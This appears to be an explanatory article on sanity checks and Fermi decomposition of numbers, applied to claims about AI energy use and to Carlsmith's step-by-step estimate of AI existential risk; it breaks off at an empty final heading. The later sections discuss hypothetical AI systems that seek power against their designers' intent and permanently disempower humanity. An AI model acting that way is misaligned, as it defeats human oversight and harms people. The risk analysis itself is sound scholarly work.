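# Sanity checks on quantitative claims about AI risk and impact

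## What is a sanity check on a number, and what can it show?

A sanity check is a quick test of whether a stated number could be true. It takes a few minutes and some round figures, and doesn't require redoing the full analysis. Scientists and engineers use sanity checks to catch slipped decimal points and wrong units in their own results, and readers can use them on published numbers. In public debate about artificial intelligence, these include estimates of the electricity a chatbot uses to answer a question, the years left until AI can do most jobs, and the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Few readers could recalculate any of these from scratch, but readers may still be able to spot an error of a factor of a thousand.

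An old misprint is a good first example. In 1972, a Philadelphia radio station and a chewing-gum company offered a free rock concert to the high school in the metropolitan area whose students submitted the most postcards with "Carefree Sugarless Gum" written on them by hand. The station counted 66.5 million cards. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) used the total as a question in an experiment on estimation, reported in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, but the article as first printed gave it as 66.5 billion. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) acknowledged the error in a footnote to *Judgmental Decomposition* and added that other papers had since cited the figure without questioning it.

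One division would have raised the question. According to FRED's *National Population* series, the United States had 209.9 million people in July 1972.

66,500,000,000 cards ÷ 209,900,000 people ≈ 317 cards per person

Every American would have had to write more than 300 cards for a contest open only to schools around one city. The correct figure, 66.5 million cards, is also strange, though much less so. Philadelphia proper had 1.95 million residents in 1970, according to the Census Bureau's *Facts by Decade*, so the total comes to about 34 cards per resident.

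### How the checks work

A sanity check starts, before any arithmetic, with the units, meaning what the number counts, over what period, and for what place. In *Telling the Truth About Damned Lies and Statistics* (2001), the sociologist Joel Best traced a claim in a 1995 journal article that the number of American children "gunned down" had doubled every year since 1950. The Children's Defense Fund, an advocacy group, had written in a yearbook that the number had doubled since 1950, and the article's author had reworded this. If there had been a single death in 1950, doubling every year would have produced about 35 trillion deaths in 1995.

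Doubled once: 2 deaths a year. Doubled every year until 1995: 2⁴⁵ ≈ 35 trillion deaths a year.

After sorting out the units, the checker can try *decomposition*, which means splitting a quantity into parts, estimating each part and recombining them. Armstrong and colleagues split the postcard question into the population of metropolitan Philadelphia, the share of people in high school, the share of those students who took part, and the number of cards each participant wrote. Round guesses might be 5 million people, 7% in high school and half of those students taking part.

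5,000,000 × 0.07 × 0.5 = 175,000 participants; 66,500,000 ÷ 175,000 = 380 cards each

At ten seconds a card, that is about an hour of writing. The misprint would require 380,000 cards each, or 44 days and nights without a break. A rough figure of this sort, built from decomposition and round numbers, is a *Fermi estimate*, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. (In experiments, splitting helped mainly with large, unfamiliar quantities and often did harm elsewhere.)

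A *bound* is a value that the true figure cannot exceed, or cannot fall below, given stated assumptions. For an upper bound on the cards, we can assume far more writing than is plausible, with all 350,000 students writing 360 cards an hour, ten hours a day, for a month.

350,000 × 30 × 10 × 360 ≈ 38 billion cards

The misprint is still well above the ceiling, but the ceiling depends on an assumed length for the contest. If the contest had run for a whole year, the same calculation would give a ceiling of about 460 billion, well above 66.5 billion.

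The last check is to compare the number's order of magnitude, or factor of ten, with that of a familiar total. The US Postal Service (USPS, 2026) counts 48.9 billion pieces of first-class mail in 1972, fewer than the misprinted number of cards, and 87.2 billion pieces of mail of all kinds.

66.5 billion ÷ 87.2 billion ≈ 0.76

Schools could have delivered their entries by the truckload instead of mailing them, so the number of cards could have exceeded the postal total. The total still gives a sense of scale, since one chewing-gum promotion would have been three quarters the size of the national mail.

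### Impossible claims, odd claims and claims that pass

A sanity check can show that a claim is false because it contradicts a known fact, as Best's doubling sentence does. Even if the series starts with a single death, the smallest possible number, it reaches 32,768 children in 1965, a year in which the FBI identified 9,960 criminal homicides of people of all ages. By 1983 it reaches 8.6 billion, nearly twice the world's population at the time, so no definition of "child" could make the sentence true.

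More often, the arithmetic shows that the claim could be true, but only under a specific assumption. Strictly speaking, the figure of 66.5 billion cards is an example. It would be right if the contest had run for a year and every high-school student in the area had spent nearly an hour and a half on it every day. Nobody would believe that, but the check is useful because it shows that anyone defending the figure has to defend 190,000 postcards per student.

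A failed check can also help locate the faulty step. In *Fermi Estimates*, Muehlhauser (2013) estimated how many new cars Americans buy each year by multiplying guesses about car dealerships, and got just over a billion. That had to be wrong, since there are only about 300 million Americans. Two of the guesses were that the United States has 2,500 counties and 300 towns per county, each with at least 10,000 people. Together these imply a US population of at least 7.5 billion, so the number of towns per county explained most or all of the error. Starting from the population instead, Muehlhauser got 5 million cars, close to the actual 2009 figure of about 5.5 million.

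Passing a sanity check is only weak evidence that a number is true, because many false numbers would pass too. If a misprint had changed 66.5 million cards to 6.65 million or 133 million, the average would have been 38 or 760 cards per participant, and neither would have raised suspicion. Suppose, to use invented probabilities, that a true figure passes a certain check 95% of the time and a false one 60% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the figure is true by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, and a failure multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or one eighth. Failing such a check is much stronger evidence than passing it, and a pass is weaker evidence when the check is looser.

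*Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) treats a good guess as a trade-off between how likely it is to be right and how many answers it rules out. In a five-horse race, the guess "one of the five will win" is certain to be right but rules out nothing. Similarly, a plausible range from a thousand to a billion will almost always contain the truth but rules out very little, so a claim that falls inside it has passed only a very weak test.

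The yearbook's claim passes every check above, but even a true and properly worded number can mislead. Best points out that the US population grew by about 73% between 1950 and 1994, so if child gun deaths doubled over those years, deaths per head of population rose by only about 16%.

### Why a surprising number may still be true

People call a number "implausible" when it contradicts something they know, but also when it merely feels too large, which is a very different complaint. When Armstrong and colleagues asked students directly for the number of postcards, the typical answer was off by a factor of 831 in one group and 351 in another. These answers must have been too low, since errors that large in the other direction would mean guesses of at least 23 billion cards. The true answer of 66.5 million would therefore have felt far too large to most of these students, even though half of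 all students in the area could write that many cards in an hour.

Muehlhauser had the same experience when estimating how many times listeners to the music site last.fm had played a certain song. The calculation gave 250,000, which seemed high to Muehlhauser, but the answer was about 2 million.

Surprise at a number is some evidence that it is wrong. A postal official's disbelief at 66.5 billion cards would be better evidence than a student's, because the official has handled many comparable totals and been corrected on some of them. But someone who has never dealt with quantities of a given kind learns little from feeling that one of them is too big. It is useful to ask which known fact the number would contradict. If there isn't one, the claim remains open, even though it is surprising.

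### Some statistical terms

A *point estimate* is a single number, while a *distribution* spreads probability over all the values a quantity might take. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy example to show how much the choice between them can change a result. Suppose the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 with intelligent life, and the probability that it has none is roughly 4 in 10⁴⁴. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead gives a galaxy with no intelligent life 21% of the time.

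The same example shows the difference between the *mean*, or average, and the *median*, the value with half the probability on either side. Across the random draws, the mean number of inhabited stars is still 100, but the median is only about 9, because a small share of draws with very large products pulls the average up. The gap was far wider when Sandberg and colleagues recombined the published guesses about detectable civilizations in the galaxy, with a mean of 53 million and a median of 100. Anyone checking an "expected" number of deaths or dollars has to know whether it is a mean or a median, since a mean can be far above any likely outcome.

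A *reference class* is a set of comparable past cases whose frequency or size serves as a starting estimate. Choosing the class is the hard part. Muehlhauser found 28,021 airline deaths from 1993 to 2012, or about 1,400 a year, but that total included cargo and other flights. A rough adjustment to count only passenger flights left about 730 a year. Both figures are fair starting points for predicting next year's deaths, though one is about twice the other.

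Once the true value is known, an estimate can be judged by its *error ratio*, which is the estimate divided by the true value, or the reverse, whichever is at least 1. If the true value is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5. Fermi used scraps of paper moved by the blast wave to estimate the yield of the first atomic bomb test at 10 kilotons of TNT. The true figure was about 20, so his error ratio was about 2.

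Probabilities need other measures. A forecaster is well *calibrated* if, for example, about 60% of the things they give a 60% chance turn out to be true. Most people are overconfident by this standard. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiments, subjects who estimated quantities directly expected 38.9% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% did.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score barely separates good and bad forecasts of rare events, which matters for catastrophes. If an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 1% will average 0.0099 and one who says it is impossible will average 0.0100,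 so it would take a great many forecasts to tell them apart by their scores.

### Why claims about AI need checking

Reference classes for AI are weak because there is no earlier case of machines coming to match people at most jobs. Forecasters rely instead on analogies such as steam power, electricity or the computer, and their estimates depend heavily on which analogy they choose. Experts have also had few similar cases from which to develop intuition, and even superforecasters, who are chosen for their top scores in forecasting tournaments, have given low odds to AI results that soon arrived.

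People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked people to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Knowing about the bias is little protection. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) found that more than 80% of the subjects who had to project case numbers expected other people to guess too low, but the subjects still guessed too low themselves. Describing the growth by its doubling time reduced the error. Doubling times are useful for AI too. Something that doubles every six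 months doubles ten times in five years and ends up 1,024 times as large, which will seem too large to almost anyone. Best could refute a doubling claim by extending it until it reached the population of the Earth. With AI, the limit is usually an amount of money, chips or electricity, and how far that can rise is itself a forecast.

Figures about AI also tend to lose their assumptions as they are repeated. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) describe how developers have disclosed less about the resources their models use while demand for numbers has grown. As a result, they write, rough estimates, some wrong and others stripped of context, have turned into misinformation. Science Feedback's *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* traces one such claim from an article on the French news site Vert to a LinkedIn post of February 2025. The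 post said that using ChatGPT-4 ten times a day for a year emits as much carbon dioxide as a flight from New York to Paris. That sentence leaves out the emissions assumed for each use and whether the flight means one passenger's share or the whole aircraft. Ten uses a day for a year is 3,650 uses, so the number to check is the implied claim that one use emits 1/3,650 as much carbon dioxide as the flight.

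## Does splitting a quantity into factors make an estimate better?

Most people would check a claim like the one about ChatGPT and the flight by splitting the emissions of one use into parts, such as the electricity used and the carbon dioxide released per unit of electricity. Multiplying guesses for the parts also multiplies their errors, so several unreliable guesses can easily give a worse answer than a single one. Splitting helps only if the errors in the parts are small enough compared with the error of a direct guess and don't all go in the same direction.

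### How the errors combine

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes the errors easier to follow. Let eᵢ be the logarithm of the estimate of factor i divided by its true value, so that eᵢ is zero for a perfect guess, positive for a high one and negative for a low one. The log error of the whole product is then the sum of the eᵢ. The variance of that sum (a measure of its spread) is

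Var(e₁ + … + eₙ) = the sum of all Var(eᵢ) + 2 × the sum of Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two errors tend to have the same sign, zero when they are independent, and negative when they tend to offset each other.

Suppose an estimate is the product of four factors and each guess is typically off by a factor of 3, meaning that its log error has a standard deviation of log 3. If the errors are independent, the covariances are zero, so the variance of the summed log errors is 4 × (log 3)² and the standard deviation is 2 × log 3. The product is then typically off by a factor of 3², or 9. If the log errors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 4 × log 3 and the product is typically off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of log errors, the product is typically off by a factor of about 16, and with 0.5 by about 32.

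MacGregor and Armstrong give a milder example, in which two factors that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high. Ten parts that are each 20% too high add up to a total 20% too high, but ten such factors multiply to 6.2 times the true value. A review of the method, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, describes products as especially sensitive to correlated errors.

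The same formula gives a break-even point. If a direct guess is typically off by a factor of 100, four factors with independent errors will do better if each is off by less than a factor of 10. If their errors are perfectly correlated, each has to be within a factor of about 3.2. But if the direct guess is only off by a factor of 2, four independent factors each have to be within a factor of about 1.4, which is hard to achieve by guessing. MacGregor and Armstrong's three conditions for a gain fit this arithmetic: the target should be hard to estimate, the parts should have smaller relative errors than the target, and the errors in the parts should not have a strong positive correlation.

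One very uncertain factor can also account for most of the error in an estimate. If three factors are typically off by 1.5 times and the fourth by 10 times, the product is typically off by about 11 times. Looking up exact values for the first three would only bring this down to 10.

An instructor's course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare estimate yearly oil imports by splitting the problem into parts. The instructor's 95% range for a direct guess would have been a million to a trillion barrels, a factor of 1,000 either way from the middle. After splitting the problem, the instructor would have been surprised if the true figure were more than ten times larger or smaller than the estimate. Four independent parts, each estimated to within about a factor of 3, would produce that narrower range. The estimate came within 10% of the true value, which must be partly luck, given a range that wide. The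 ranges are also the instructor's own judgment, and people usually make such ranges too narrow.

Ideally, errors in the factors offset each other, and a consistent definition can make this happen. In the postcard problem, someone who counts every student who sent even one card as a participant will estimate a high participation rate but a low average number of cards per participant, and the two effects cancel in the product. They don't cancel if the same person pictures casual entrants when guessing the participation rate and obsessive ones when guessing the number of cards.

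### The first experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested 151 students from the Wharton School. Half answered questions directly, and the other half answered a list of smaller questions, whose answers the researchers then multiplied. Besides the postcards, the problems covered the number of American families, high-school dropouts, packs of Polaroid color film and pounds of tobacco produced. Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the decompositions before they knew the true answers, which matters because it is easy to find a split that works once you know the answer.

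The students who answered in parts did worse in only one of 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine. Splitting made little difference for the number of families, where the typical direct answer was already within a factor of 1.4. For tobacco, the split version had fourteen questions, including how many cigarettes a smoker smokes a day and how many a pound of tobacco makes. Students can answer questions like these from everyday life, but hardly any would know how much tobacco 1.8 billion pounds is. Across all three groups of students, 64% of the direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones.

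The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. In one group, the median error ratio for tobacco fell from 103 to 2.1, but in the other two it fell only from 18 to 7.4 and from 9.0 to 5.7. Each median comes from about 25 people. Few of the students who answered directly wrote down any calculations, so the experiment compares splitting with a quick guess, not with careful thought.

Splitting a quantity can improve an estimate and still leave it useless if one of the factors is itself hard to guess. On the postcard question, splitting cut the median error ratio from 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another. If the typical error was again an underestimate, a ratio of 148 means an answer of about 450,000 cards. With the earlier guess of 175,000 participants, that is 2.6 cards each instead of 380. Most of the students could presumably make a fair guess at the population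 of Philadelphia, but they had no idea how many postcards a teenager would write to win a concert.

Anyone checking a number in the news also has to come up with the decomposition. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 people who made their own with 11 who were given one. Those who made their own did worse on both problems, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

### When splitting made things worse

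By 1994, MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that the gains came mainly from very large, unfamiliar numbers. They reexamined the 1975 data and a similar study from 1988. On nine such problems, splitting had reduced the typical error ratio from 99 to 3.0 in one study and from 18 to 5.7 in the other. On five problems with smaller numbers that people broadly agreed on, splitting had raised it from 1.8 to 2.3.

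They then ran a new experiment with 280 people recruited through advertisements in a university newspaper, and collected 1,078 estimates on ten problems. The answers to six of the problems had at least seven digits, and the answers to the other four had at most four. The table gives the geometric mean of the error ratios for each problem.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
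|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area, square miles | 3,540,940 | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Auto accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
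| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| World wheat production, bushels per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities and worsened them for three of the four small ones. The gains for area, accidents and wheat are far too large to be chance, but those for shoes and pants could easily be noise. MacGregor and Armstrong report roughly a 20-fold improvement for the large quantities, which overstates the gain. They subtracted one error ratio from the other for each problem and took the median difference. For shoes, this gives an improvement of about 4, even though the error shrank by a factor of only 1.3. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold across the six problems.

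The estimates of auto accidents show why splitting can help so much. Three quarters of the people who guessed directly put the number at 1.5 million or less, which was at least 16 times too low. MacGregor and Armstrong argue that people with no feel for a very large quantity tend to replace it with a more reasonable-looking number. Asking more people wouldn't have fixed this, since nearly all of them guessed too low.

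The error ratio of 1.9 for the split version is doubtful, though. In the same paper, MacGregor and Armstrong report that a quarter of the split estimates were at or below 1.2 million, at least 20 times too low, and another quarter were at or above 63 million, at least 2.6 times too high. Even if all the other estimates had been exactly right, the average error ratio would have been about 2.7.

(20 × 2.6)^(1/4) ≈ 2.7

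So either the average or the quartiles must be wrong. If the quartiles are right, the true figure was probably closer to 10, which would still be a big improvement on 93.

Splitting the question about Argentine immigrants made the estimates worse, for reasons that follow from the error arithmetic. The middle half of the direct guesses fell between 2,000 and 20,000. The middle half of the split estimates ran from about 4,000 to 550,000, so at least three quarters of them were above the true value of 2,800. MacGregor and Armstrong found that people disagreed about each part as much as they disagreed about the total, and that the errors in the parts were not independent. One part was the US population, and the typical guess for it was off by a factor of about 2, far too little to explain the overall error, a factor of 47.

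Starting from the population probably made the problem harder. To get from about 250 million people to 2,800 immigrants, the other factors together have to reduce the number about 90,000-fold. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to guess very small numbers too high, just as they guess very large ones too low. So a decomposition can replace a manageable four-digit number with a very large one and a very small one. The population is easy to look up, though, and Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, gave it to their subjects.

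MacGregor and Armstrong end with a procedure for deciding when to split an estimate. It includes a trial run with about 20 people and a rule to keep the direct guess if people agree more closely on it than on the split version. But agreement is a poor guide when everyone has the same bias. The rule would have failed on their own best example, auto accidents, where people agreed more closely on the direct guesses than on the split ones even though the direct guesses were off by a factor of 93.

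Even where splitting works, it mostly removes huge errors and doesn't make answers precise. Across all ten problems, only 9.0% of the split estimates came within 10% of the truth, slightly less than the share of direct estimates that did. That is usually fine for a sanity check, since the aim is to catch a figure that is wrong by a factor of 100, but splitting is a poor way to decide whether a figure should have been 30% lower.

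### Splitting in groups

Recent experiments suggest that splitting can also help with small numbers, at least when people do it together. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026), people in Argentina answered eight questions alone, discussed four of them in an online chat in groups of four, and then answered alone again. The questions included the number of steps inside the Obelisk of Buenos Aires (206) and the kilograms of ice cream an Argentine eats in a year (7). The largest correct answer was 10,800, so none would count as extreme by the 1994 standard.

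In study 1 (500 people), trained raters scored each conversation for how much the group broke the problem into parts. Groups that split the problem more made smaller errors, but the correlation was only −0.20, so the scores account for about 4% of the variation in error. Some other difference between the groups could explain the correlation, although groups that split the problem more had not been more accurate before the discussion, and groups that talked longer were not significantly more accurate.

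Study 2 (240 people) was a randomized comparison. Half of the groups watched a video telling them to split the problem, and the other half watched one telling them to share their initial guesses and combine them however they liked. The groups told to split had smaller errors, with an effect size of d = 0.26. If errors in both conditions followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen splitting group would have a smaller error than a randomly chosen sharing group about 57% of the time. The evidence for this gain is weak. A rank-based test gives p = 0.039, but the 95% confidence interval for d runs from −0.09 to 0.61, which includes zero.

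Another reason for caution is that the team discarded answers far from the median for a question. The accuracy comparison in study 2 covered 69 of 89 conversations in the sharing condition and 60 of 90 in the splitting condition. Some groups may have failed to agree on an answer. But if splitting produced more extreme answers and the analysis dropped them, the comparison makes splitting look more accurate than it was. The Argentine immigrants example suggests that this could have happened.

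All 160 people in study 3 were told to split the quantities into factors, but half worked in groups and half alone. Both halves improved on the questions they worked through, and the people in groups improved more (d = 0.58 for the difference in improvement). They also finished with smaller errors (d = 0.26). Phrases such as "too much" and "better" were more common in the groups, so Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues suggest that other people catch bad guesses about the parts. This is plausible, since "15 steps per floor" is easier to argue with than "250 steps". But no groups in study 3 talked without splitting, so the study can't show how much of the extra gain came simply from working with other people.

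In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024) asked 285 people for facts about animals, such as how long a zebra lives. Some then thought of two similar animals they knew more about and estimated again. Averaging the first and second answers cut the error by only 2.6% to 3.9%, and by about 1% or less when the analysis left out the participants with the largest and smallest changes. Despite the title, this method is closer to using a reference class than to splitting a quantity into factors, so the results are little evidence for or against Fermi estimates.

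### What carries over to AI

Many quantities in the debate about AI are extreme and uncertain, like those for which splitting improved estimates in the 1994 study. Few people have a feel for the number of calculations it takes to train a large model, or for a trillion dollars of spending. A direct guess at such a number may be off by a factor of 100 or more, so splitting it into factors can give a better estimate even if the guesses for those factors are quite inaccurate.

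Some AI quantities don't meet the condition that the parts should be easier to estimate than the whole. For the emissions from one chatbot use, the carbon dioxide released per unit of electricity is public for most grids, but the electricity per use often isn't. Someone who has no better idea of the electricity than of the emissions gains almost nothing by splitting the estimate, as the example with one very uncertain factor showed. For other quantities, such as the output that AI will add to the economy in ten years, every factor may be about as uncertain as the total. Splitting such a quantity into five factors gives a calculation that looks far more careful than a guess but may well be less accurate.

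Correlated errors are also likely, because many of the factors in an AI forecast depend on how fast the technology improves. Suppose someone forecasts the use of AI by multiplying the number of users, the tasks each user hands over and the computation per task. If models improve faster than expected, all three could be higher than forecast. With each factor off by 3 times, the product would be off by 27 times if the errors moved together, against about 6.7 times if they were independent. One remedy is to do the estimate once for fast progress and once for slow progress, so that the uncertainty about the pace of progress is explicit and counted only once. The same problem comes up when people multiply the probabilities of steps leading to an event.

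*Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* also recommends splitting the same quantity in several different ways and combining the results. This is good advice for estimates about AI as long as the splits really are different. For example, two calculations of a data center's cost, one from its power supply and one from its number of chips, can check each other unless both start from the same leaked figure.

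The experiments also don't show whether splitting improves forecasts about AI, whichever factors are chosen. They used questions with answers in almanacs and other records, so somebody had already counted the quantity, and often its parts as well. Forecasts about AI have no such answers yet. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* points out that even for ordinary forecasting, only a few studies have compared split forecasts with direct ones.

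Splitting a forecast into factors helps people find out what they disagree about, even if it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. Two people whose estimates differ 50-fold may find that they agree on every factor but one. They can then argue about that factor, and perhaps look for data on it.

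## When does multiplying the probabilities of steps mislead?

People split probabilities into parts as well as quantities. If an event can only happen after several other things have happened, a forecaster can estimate the chance of each step and multiply. The chain rule of probability theory guarantees the answer, provided that each probability assumes all the earlier steps have already happened:

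P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The second and third factors are *conditional probabilities*, which account for any dependence between the steps, so the steps don't have to be independent. But people have to estimate these probabilities by judgment, and as with quantities, small errors in the same direction compound.

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11; 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35; 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the correct probability for each of ten steps is 90%, a forecaster who estimates 80% for each will end up with an overall probability less than a third of the correct one.

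### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first released in 2021) contains the best-known calculation of this kind about AI. Carlsmith, who worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power over people. He defines an existential catastrophe loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do. Here, such a system is *misaligned* if it would seek power in ways its designers didn't intend.

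| Step (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
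| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is correct, and Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. The running product is useful because each row is a forecast that readers can judge separately. For example, anyone who accepts the first four numbers accepts a 14% chance that misaligned AI does damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas by 2070.

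Carlsmith treats the 5% as a lower bound, since a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the steps were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, with no strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also tried low and high values for all the steps, which gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. The range is wide because differences in each step compound. Six steps of 46% each give 1%, and six steps of 86% each give 40%. Nobody can confidently rule out either set of numbers by intuition.

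In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the steps. Modest increases would double the original estimate, such as ten percentage points each for steps 1, 3 and 4 and five each for steps 2 and 5.

0.75 × 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.45 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

An appendix repeats the estimate with only three steps, to test whether having many steps had pushed the total down. It keeps the 65% chance that such systems are feasible, then gives a 35% chance that alignment is the harder path and a 20% chance of catastrophe after that. The product is 4.6%, slightly below the six-step figure, so there is no sign that the extra steps lowered the total. The test is weak, as Carlsmith admits, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The appendix also restates the steps as chances that things go well, but these are just the original numbers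 subtracted from 100%.

### Other people's numbers for the same steps

Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The table shows eight reviewers' answers alongside Carlsmith's. The last column gives each reviewer's overall probability of catastrophe by 2070, which didn't have to equal the product of the step probabilities.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Product | Own overall figure |
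|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
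| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |

David Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, and almost all of the gap comes from steps 3 and 5. Only Daniel Kokotajlo gave an overall figure far from the product of his step probabilities. His figure is 21 points higher, and some of that difference may be for catastrophes that don't follow the six steps. He was one of the reviewers who worried that multiplying steps pushes estimates down.

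In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah went through the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%. That is close to Carlsmith's estimate for such a speculative question, but Shah used the same six steps, so the agreement is not evidence that those steps are the right ones.

Carlsmith also reports a 2023 exercise in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters' median answers to the six questions multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. This fivefold gap doesn't by itself show that multiplying lowers the answer, because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. The median answers to two steps can come from different people, so the product of the medians may match nobody's view. As a better test, the survey also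 asked each forecaster whether the product of their own answers differed from their direct estimate, and in which direction.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo's worry has had a name since 2016, when Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* described how people can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough stages. Yudkowsky writes about AI risk and is among those most convinced that advanced AI would be catastrophic, so he has a stake in the matter, but his example was about politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave each a 50% chance.

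0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%

By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six steps. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination. His win alone doesn't show that Silver's original 2% estimate was wrong, since about one in fifty candidates with a 2% chance should win. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence of a flaw, although the markets also reflected seven months of news that came out after Silver's estimate.

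Yudkowsky's main explanation is that people don't update enough on the earlier steps. Silver was probably picturing the Trump he expected in 2015 trying to win delegates, rather than a Trump who had already won several contests. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there was a one-in-three chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage 90% of the time, and a two-in-three chance that he was a weak one, who would pass each stage 30% of the time. Seen from the start, every stage has a 50% chance, just as Silver said. But the chance of passing all six is

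1/3 × 0.9⁶ + 2/3 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 18%

which is eleven times Silver's figure. Each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong, so the correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 66%, 79%, 86%, 89% and 90%. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 79%, not far from the markets' 74%.

The same thing happens with Carlsmith's steps. The four people in the table with the lowest numbers for step 3 also have the lowest numbers for step 5, presumably because a general outlook, such as how abruptly they expect AI to improve or how well they expect institutions to respond, affects both. If someone trusts all nine people equally, the average for step 5 is 48%. But if steps 1 to 4 happened, that would be evidence in favor of the people who had expected them, and the average for step 5, weighted accordingly, would be 70%. Someone who wrote down 48% would be making the error Yudkowsky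 describes without realizing it.

Yudkowsky also thinks that people avoid probabilities close to 100%, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. To match the markets in March 2016, a forecaster would have needed something like 90% for winning the remaining delegates and 80% for the convention, which Yudkowsky points out would have sounded very overconfident. If the right figure is 95% for each of ten steps and a cautious person says 85%, the product falls from 60% to 20%. Caution has the opposite effect on very unlikely steps. Someone unwilling to go below 5% will overstate the chance of a one-in-a-thousand step by a factor of 50.

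The remaining error is to overlook other routes to the outcome. If a catastrophe can happen without step 2, multiplying the probabilities of the six steps gives the probability of only one route to it. Yudkowsky doesn't think this error played much part in Silver's forecast, and Carlsmith explicitly allowed for other routes.

Someone who knows nothing about six steps might draw each probability at random between 10% and 90%. Each would average 50%, so their product would average 1.6%, the same as Silver's figure. We therefore learn very little about the event from a low product of six middling numbers. Carlsmith's 5% is higher than this baseline because he used 80% and 95% for steps he thought were that likely.

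### Multiplying can still be right

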